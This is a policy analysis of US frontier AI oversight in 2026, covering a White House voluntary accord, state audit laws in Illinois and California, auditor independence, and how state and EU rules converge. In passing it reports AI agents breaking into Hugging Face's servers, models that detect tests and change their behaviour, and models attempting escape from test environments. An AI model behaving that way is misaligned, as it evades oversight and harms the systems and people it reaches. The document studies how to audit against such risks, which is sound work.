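On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments, as had Microsoft and Amazon, which are not among the six.

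The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
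4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord is vague, but it contains a promise. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, counts 308 words in the accord and objects that it uses "should" throughout. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a closing passage in which the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

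The signatories face no penalty for breaking the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers requires companies to publish anything. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might never learn of a serious fault the auditor found. In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, which included public reporting. It is stronger in that an outsider checks the company's controls, whereas in 2023 the companies promised only that outside experts would test their models.

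Business Standard points out that the accord has no common auditor or testing method. One company's auditor might try to break through its controls while another's only reads the manual, and both companies could truthfully say they had passed.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published a timetable that evening. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review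 their compliance by that date too.

Dates make a pledge easier to check. In January, a journalist or advocacy group can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. However, hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. How much they could verify would depend on their access to the company, a central question for the new audit laws in Illinois and California.

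The order of the deadlines is also slightly odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor would presumably check. An experienced auditor could use that month to help the company write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Because the standards are internal, each company can also decide how demanding to make them.

A company could therefore meet every deadline without changing much. It could give an existing safety team a new title, sign a contract with an auditor, write down its current practices as its minimum standards and hold one board meeting. An outsider could not easily tell this symbolic compliance from a serious effort, because both would produce the same announcements.

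The pledges may become mandatory. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn them into law. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI developers should have to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, until about the beginning of February 2027.

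### When a broken pledge becomes deception

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge does not normally break the law, but it may if it misleads its customers about the pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the agency's test for deception, as set out in Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and must matter to the consumer's decision.

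Suppose one of the six companies tells hospitals that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls work, when the auditor actually reported serious faults, and a hospital buys access to the model partly because of that claim. Even though no law required the audit, the FTC would have a good case because the statement was false, a reasonable buyer would have believed it, and it affected the purchase.

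It would have a much weaker case against a company that simply failed to hire an auditor by 31 December. The company could reply that it had meant to hire one, and few people choose a chatbot because of a deadline in a White House statement. An advocacy group that wants to use this remedy should collect what companies tell their customers about the accord, because those claims are easier to enforce than the accord itself.

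The FTC also continues to pursue false claims about AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), chairman Andrew Ferguson says the agency is focusing on companies whose marketing promises more than their products deliver. The agency has been less willing to act on what AI products can do. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce thousands of realistic customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation.

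In a recent case, three marketing companies told clients that they could target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices, when they were really reselling email lists. They agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) finalised the orders in August. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) explains that the money goes to customers and that the companies may not repeat such claims. They face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 only if they later violate the orders. A frontier developer might have to repay far more because it has far more customers, but the penalties themselves would be of little concern to it.

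Deception law protects people who believed a false statement, but the victims of a dangerous model may never have heard the developer's promises. Hugging Face was harmed because agents broke into its servers, not because it had trusted a claim about OpenAI's testing. The ban on unfair practices could fit such harm better, and Baker Botts describes the FTC's current investigation of AI companies as covering both unfair and deceptive practices. Under deception law, as under SB 53, a company can also reduce its exposure by saying less.

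The remedy also depends on whether officials want to use it. Ferguson is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, doubts that the agency will seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. States have similar laws and could enforce them even if the FTC does not act. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on allegedly misleading claims about the safety of its testing, and a ruling would help show how far such laws apply to these claims.

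### The case for self-policing

Trump argues that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI, and that regulation must not get in the way. This is a reasonable objection to some rules, such as a long government review before every release, but a poor one to making the accord binding. The signatories have already said they will adopt its controls, so a law requiring those controls would mainly affect a company that failed to keep its word.

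Voluntary commitments can be made faster than laws. The companies signed ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the White House published their deadlines about nine weeks later. California's frontier AI law took effect more than a year after the veto of SB 1047. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, which is useful while nobody knows which ones work best. But that is a reason to start with voluntary commitments, which the US government already did in 2023.

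Clayton expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and points to the risk-management models used by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Unlike those agencies and the European Commission, however, Clayton's task force has no power to punish a firm that gives a poor answer.

The companies argue that they need people to trust their products. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta describes the accord as a way to give customers confidence and as a starting point that the whole industry could accept. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the White House meeting that "safety is how trust is earned". Companies do lose business when their models misbehave in public. The 2023 scores suggest that this pressure is weaker where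 customers can't see what a company does, as with the security of its weights. Those hidden precautions matter most if the danger is a stolen model.

### The critics' case

In an NPR interview (WBOI, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*, 2026), Khan calls the accord "laughably toothless" and argues that officials should enforce the laws that already ban hacking, deception and the sale of defective products. She is right that the accord has no penalties of its own. But it can help officials enforce those laws, because a company that advertises its audits gives them a specific claim to check.

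AI Central probably overstates its case when it argues that the companies gave up nothing because every leading developer already has the four layers. Outside evaluations of models are common, but an auditor under the accord would examine whether the company's own controls work. Bengio and colleagues had found no standardised external audits, even of whether developers follow their frameworks. The accord could therefore really change some companies if they hire auditors to do more than approve what already exists.

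AI Central has a better point when it complains that the companies agreed to less than they had recently demanded in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. He described the accord as only "a start". A company that wants strict rules may reasonably sign a weak agreement if its competitors would reject a stronger one, but the least willing signatory then strongly influences what everyone promises.

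The newsletter also warns that Congress might copy the accord into law, which would mean that six large companies had in effect written the rules for everyone else. Smaller developers would then have to pay for auditors and board committees that their larger rivals already had. Legislators can limit this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does for most duties in SB 53. They could also consult outside researchers and the companies that didn't sign before treating the four layers as a finished design.

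Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the administration's approach lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. The 2023 commitments partly address this objection, because they outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI. However, the White House set up no system to monitor them, so the public had to rely on academics to find out whether companies kept their promises.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this cooperation between competitors could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. A statute would reduce that risk because companies do not need an agreement with one another to follow the same law.

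## Outside audits in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California followed in September with two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

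The law firm Cooley notes that two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't require audits, so those states mostly depend on what developers report about themselves. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, but those auditors will report only to the companies' own boards. Illinois auditors must meet independence conditions and write a report that the public can read at least in part.

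### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois Act covers the same large developers as SB 53. From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a safety framework on the same ten subjects. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough.

The auditor first checks whether the framework covers everything the statute requires, and then whether the company follows the framework. If a developer has promised outside testers three weeks with every new model, the auditor can look at the contracts and the dates the testers got access. The public would see only the release date and whatever the company chose to publish about the testing. The auditor also checks the company's transparency reports, its public statements about compliance and the confidential summaries it sends the state about risks from internal use.

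The Illinois Act limits the audit to its section on frameworks and transparency, though *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor can still examine how a company responds to incidents, because the framework has to describe that, but doesn't have to check whether the company should have reported one to the state, which is a significant omission after the Hugging Face intrusion.

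The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because a leaked description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. However, an auditor who couldn't take notes would struggle to defend a finding that the company disputed. The Act also doesn't mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that a model is necessary "material" when the only way to check a claim is to run it, but a reluctant company could argue that it isn't.

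The report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. That assessment may be the most useful part, since governance had the widest gap in SaferAI's scores.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in SB 53.

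Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. The EU's AI Office has more access, at least to frameworks, which it receives unredacted.

A company that skips the audit, fails to publish a compliant report or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. A critical audit may give the attorney general evidence of a violation, though it is not itself a violation. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

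The audit could therefore make the fines more effective without raising them, because the state would discover more breaches. But if a developer would gain $10 million by releasing a model early, a $1 million fine would be too small to outweigh that gain, even if the state were certain to detect the breach. Audits backed by these penalties should work best for promises that cost little to keep, such as keeping proper records, and worst for expensive ones, such as delaying a release.

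### Compliance audits and safety audits

A company can pass an audit of whether it follows its framework and still fail an audit of whether its models are safe.

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release a model if no more than 2% of attempts to get dangerous biological instructions out of it succeed. Outside testers make 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. The company records the result, a senior executive signs the decision, and the model goes on sale. An auditor would correctly find that the company had followed its framework. But someone who made 100 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, would have an 87% chance of getting the instructions at least once (1 − 0.98^100). The framework's limit is too loose, and the Illinois Act does not set a stricter one.

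Conversely, a company that skips a promised test on a harmless model would fail a compliance audit without having endangered anyone.

California's legislature considered writing this distinction into law. A State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two sets of standards, one for whether a system meets the state's legal requirements and another for whether it goes substantially beyond them and reflects emerging best practice. The final law omits this division and defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

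Still, a compliance audit can reveal real dangers, because many safety failures are procedural. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, one OpenAI team's early warning signs did not reach the leaders who needed them. An auditor might find that problem just by reading the incident log and asking who received it, provided that the company had promised in its framework to pass such warnings on.

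### What tests can prove

How much confidence an audit deserves depends heavily on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as outside testers do now. Higher levels require deeper access to a company's models, records and staff. At the highest, auditors check continuously and could catch a company that was trying to deceive them. The paper treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The top two levels depend on methods that still need development.

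Illinois does not specify a level. An auditor with generous access to internal records could probably exceed the lowest level on governance questions. But an annual review of documents the company supplies is poorly suited to detecting deliberate deception.

A more basic objection applies even if the company is honest. Developers have to describe how they assess and limit risks such as a model evading their control, and much of their evidence comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model tasks and watch what it does. A single success in such a test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but testing cannot prove that the model never will.

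For example, a model might try to break out of its test environment in one task out of every 10,000. If testers gave it 1,000 tasks, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. They would need roughly 30,000 tasks without an attempt to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. If customers then gave the model 10 million tasks, it would make about 1,000 attempts at that rate.

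Even this calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way on both. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). Running more tests of the same kind would not solve that problem.

Behavioural tests are therefore weak proof of compliance when a developer claims that a model won't do something. They are good proof of a narrower claim, such as that testers made 1,000 attempts by a stated method and saw no escape. Auditors should certify only the narrower claim. They can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally in a test, such as whether the test environment has a route to the internet or whether staff can shut the model down within minutes. Because such evidence is available, much of the case for auditing survives the objection,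 but a clean audit still shouldn't be treated as a certificate of safety.

### California regulates the auditors first

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates who may conduct AI audits, and SB 813, which lets the state give some auditors a special credential. Advocates had supported the bills as a pair. In a June letter, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called them complementary parts of one framework for safety and accountability.

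AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state's Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Mondaq adds that auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, state the limits of each audit and propose remedies for the problems they find.

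Under SB 813, California will designate auditors who can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems as "independent verification organizations". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria and requires it to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can suspend an organization for a conflict of interest, a misleading report or poor cybersecurity. It can't make a developer hire one, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

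The main incentive to volunteer for an audit is a clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the clause's exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer could use a clean report to show that it took care, but an injured person could use a critical one to show that the developer knew of the danger.

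This clause could lead to what Lauren Edelman described in American employment law, where judges came to treat the existence of a policy as evidence of fair treatment. A court that gave credit for any audit would encourage developers to buy the least demanding one. Courts would do better to ask what the auditor examined, what the auditor could not examine, and whether the company fixed any problems the auditor found. The words "not conclusive" allow courts to ask these questions.

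A state that required audits before regulating auditors would have to accept whoever offered the service. Illinois has taken some of that risk. Its Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although no standardised external audits of developers' frameworks existed as recently as February 2026. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

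### From registration to state standards

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed them up. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations. Mondaq gives two dates for the opening of the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date is more likely because it appears in a list of deadlines that separates the registry from the criteria.

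The order also sought advice on requiring outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and a way to shut down dangerous models. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The most important one would have the state set baseline standards for all frontier developers, with independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

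The developer in the biological example passed because it had chosen a lenient limit. State standards would address that flaw, since the recommendations would let an auditor compare the model with a limit set by the state. The state would then have to decide how much risk is too much, which current laws leave to developers, and a standard that was too specific could soon become outdated. Dividing the work between the state and auditors might reduce that problem, since an auditor can change a test faster than a legislature can change a law, but it would also give auditors considerable power over what the standards meant in practice.

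Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, though the developer could challenge the order in court. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design their successors.

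None of this is binding unless the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic executive Tino Cuéllar welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse particular measures.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

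Both states let developers pay their auditors but forbid payments that depend on the audit's result. Illinois also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. In California, a verification organization may charge only reasonable market rates, which makes it harder for a developer to disguise a reward as a generous fee.

These rules stop the crudest forms of influence, but an auditor may still want to be hired again next year. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires a real one. A trial is a sensible way to find problems early, but it could also show a developer which auditor is the most lenient.

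Auditors may depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for running AI models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. These arrangements don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. Investigators need AI to get through so many agent records, and somebody has to pay for the computing. But a less cooperative company could withhold credits or withdraw them halfway through, and a small non-profit would struggle to replace them.

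The prospect of a job with the company being audited creates another conflict of interest. AB 1405 forbids auditors to negotiate for or accept employment with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that period, an auditor could sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the company within days.

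The most direct remedy is for state officials to assign auditors to developers, an option raised for consideration in the November recommendations. Developers could still pay for the audits, but they couldn't reward lenient auditors with more work. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, so it could add audit costs to that charge and pay the auditors itself.

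*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an alternative, a shared standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Such a body would depend less on any one company than an auditor with a single large client would. It might still be lenient with all of them, particularly if strict tests would delay every member's products. Having the state assign auditors seems the better protection, provided that the state has staff who can recognise a good auditor.

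Rules on evidence can also help. California's privacy agency has proposed regulations for audits of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* explains that auditors would have to test the brokers' systems and could not base their findings mainly on managers' assurances or the existence of a policy. A broker's executives would also have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that nobody had tried to influence the audit. Illinois has no equivalent for AI. Adding one would be easy and would make symbolic compliance harder, because a developer could not pass an audit just by presenting well-written policies.

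### Too few auditors

Few people can do these audits. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An auditor also needs skills that a machine learning researcher may lack, such as tracing a decision through a company's records and knowing when an explanation is incomplete.

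The movement of experts between governments, research groups and developers makes independence even harder. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, calls for the state to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Cuéllar, one of Ziosi's twelve co-authors, has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they show how hard it would be to staff an audit with people who know the subject well and have no ties to the companies.

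Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bars an auditing firm from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. This keeps people from judging their own work, but it also rules out some of those who know best where a company's problems are. The rule is still worth having because an auditor can interview those people without employing them.

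Mixed teams are a partial solution. Illinois lets an auditor contract with technical experts instead of employing them, so an accounting firm could bring in machine learning specialists for a few months. California exempts licensed accountants from some of AB 1405's requirements because they already answer to a professional board. Accountants know how to collect evidence and resist a client's pressure, but they would need a lot of help to judge the quality of a test for bioweapons knowledge.

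Fewer duplicate audits would also save scarce time. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements, so one thorough examination could serve several purposes. The November recommendations would put a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If auditors and university researchers could use it, they would depend less on developers for computing power, and more people could learn auditing outside the companies. Training them will take years, though, and the first Illinois audits are due in 2028.

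## How rules converge across states and countries

California, New York and Illinois now have nearly the same law on frontier AI. New York and Illinois use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten subjects for a safety framework, although Illinois will not require frameworks until 2028.

In July 2025 the states seemed more likely to adopt different rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that very different approaches could leave developers with a patchwork of rules, and New York's legislature had just passed a bill that would have banned some releases. A year later the three laws had become a de facto national standard, according to the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

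Some of the same duties appear abroad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce risks. They agree much less on which models, risks and harms the rules should cover, and CSIS concludes that the EU covers more of each than any American state.

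### How New York came to adopt California's text

The RAISE Act began as a much stricter bill. Its sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, wanted developers to have a safety plan reviewed by a third party, disclose major security incidents and not fire employees who flag risks. The text on the New York State Senate's website also banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

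Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower protections before they passed the bill in June 2025, and before Governor Kathy Hochul began to negotiate. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) places both changes in an earlier amendment, and the law firm Willkie (2025) listed no audit among the duties in the version that passed. CSIS attributes the removal of the audit requirement to fierce opposition. On whistleblowers, Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in question.

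New York governors can agree to sign a bill in return for later changes. After California enacted SB 53, Governor Hochul used this power to propose replacing New York's entire AI safety bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. The sponsors won back a few provisions, and Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article.

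| | As introduced | As passed, June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for which companies are covered | Spending on computing | Spending on computing | Revenue, for most duties |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

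The final law is weaker than the bill in almost every respect, but somewhat stronger than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write rules, which California's agency mostly can't. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling on AI safety.

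### The cost of copying

New York and Illinois also copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion in any of the three states.

Bores's original bill would probably have covered the incident. That bill required a report when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when a technical control failed critically, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed the evidence of increased risk, but they could not have relied on the absence of injuries or deception.

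A developer that operates nationwide has to report an incident if even one state's definition covers it. Suppose each of three states, drafting independently, had a 50% chance of covering some new kind of incident. At least one would cover it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). If two states copied the third, the chance would stay at 50%. Real drafters read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage of separate drafting is smaller than this example suggests. Still, copying a definition into other states' laws does little to protect against an error in the original.

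New York may be able to fix its version sooner than the others. According to MultiState, the new office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for reports of serious break-ins without waiting for the legislature.

However, the Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. MultiState thinks this limit could protect it from a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can burden trade between them. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, argues that several state AI proposals raise problems under that doctrine. The limit also means that New York's law might not reach an unreleased model that a company builds and tests entirely in California, even though an unreleased model did most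 of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, uses the term "reverse federalism" for states passing laws that mirror one another until they add up to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wants states to agree on safety frameworks with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warns against "policy creep" beyond these elements and thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

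Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the plan as a backup, adopted because the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing. The plan also marks a change in what OpenAI accepts. In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to let international and federal frameworks count towards compliance with state law, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. OpenAI warned in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* that the state could do to AI what its environmental review law had done to housing. By mid-2026 the company was endorsing Illinois's mandatory audits, which pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode.

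OpenAI does not want the states to keep this role permanently. Its June 2026 blueprint for Congress proposed a federal framework similar to Illinois's that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same risks. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a federal centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, found that political committees backed by OpenAI's president were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules.

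These positions are consistent if OpenAI mainly wants a single set of rules it can accept. That is a reasonable goal for a company, and its support may have helped Illinois keep its audits. But states that copy only what the largest developers accept will never find out whether stricter rules would have worked. California's November recommendations, which include state safety standards and emergency shutdowns, go well beyond Lehane's list. OpenAI's response to them will show how much it values agreement between states when the first state to act wants stricter rules.

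### What one compliance programme could cover

Kodama and Chen compare California's law with the EU code. They give New York's law only a paragraph because it is so similar to California's. Adding New York and Illinois to their comparison shows where a developer could satisfy all four jurisdictions with the same work.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model has a link to the state | Same as California | From 10^25 operations, or if the AI Office designates the model; no revenue test |
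| Risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, in more detail | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office unredacted; public summary where necessary |
| Internal use of models | Regular risk summaries to the state | Same | Same | No separate regular report |
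| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Company discloses how far it used evaluators | Same | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

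All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CSIS gives Illinois's normal deadline as 15 days. DWT, which analysed the bill the legislature sent to the governor, gives 72 hours, so CSIS may have used an earlier version.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers about six times as many models as the states' threshold of 10^26, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI that CSIS cites. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The estimates probably miss some models, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. CSIS infers that the state laws cover only xAI and OpenAI, yet Anthropic has published a compliance framework that closely follows California's statute.

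A developer covered by all four regimes could write one framework that is as detailed as the EU code requires and includes every risk on either list, then publish a version that addresses the ten subjects the states require. OpenAI already uses one document for both California and the EU. The same test results could go into the EU model report and the American transparency reports.

Incident reporting rules are harder to combine. The newsletter writer lockestep1776, in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, argues that a developer covered by both New York and California law will obey the shorter deadline, so New York's 72 hours has made California's 15 days irrelevant in practice. This is largely right for released models once New York's law takes effect in January 2027. But a model with no link to New York would still face only California's deadline, and reporting to one state does not satisfy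 the duty to report to the other. If a model disrupted a European hospital network, the EU's two-day deadline would be shorter than New York's. A sensible company would prepare to report within 24 hours and then work out which authorities to notify.

Some duties require separate work for each regime. Illinois's auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, while the EU's outside evaluators test the model, so neither can replace the other. New York requires a large developer to file a statement of its ownership and pay a share of the new office's costs, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois requires the company to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees. These tasks cost money, but none of them seems to force a company to break another regime's rules, which is when a patchwork does the most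 harm.

### From shared terms to a treaty

Jurisdictions can converge to very different degrees. In the loosest form, they share terms, as the three states already do. Shared terms make laws easier to compare, but two regulators could define catastrophic risk identically and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe.

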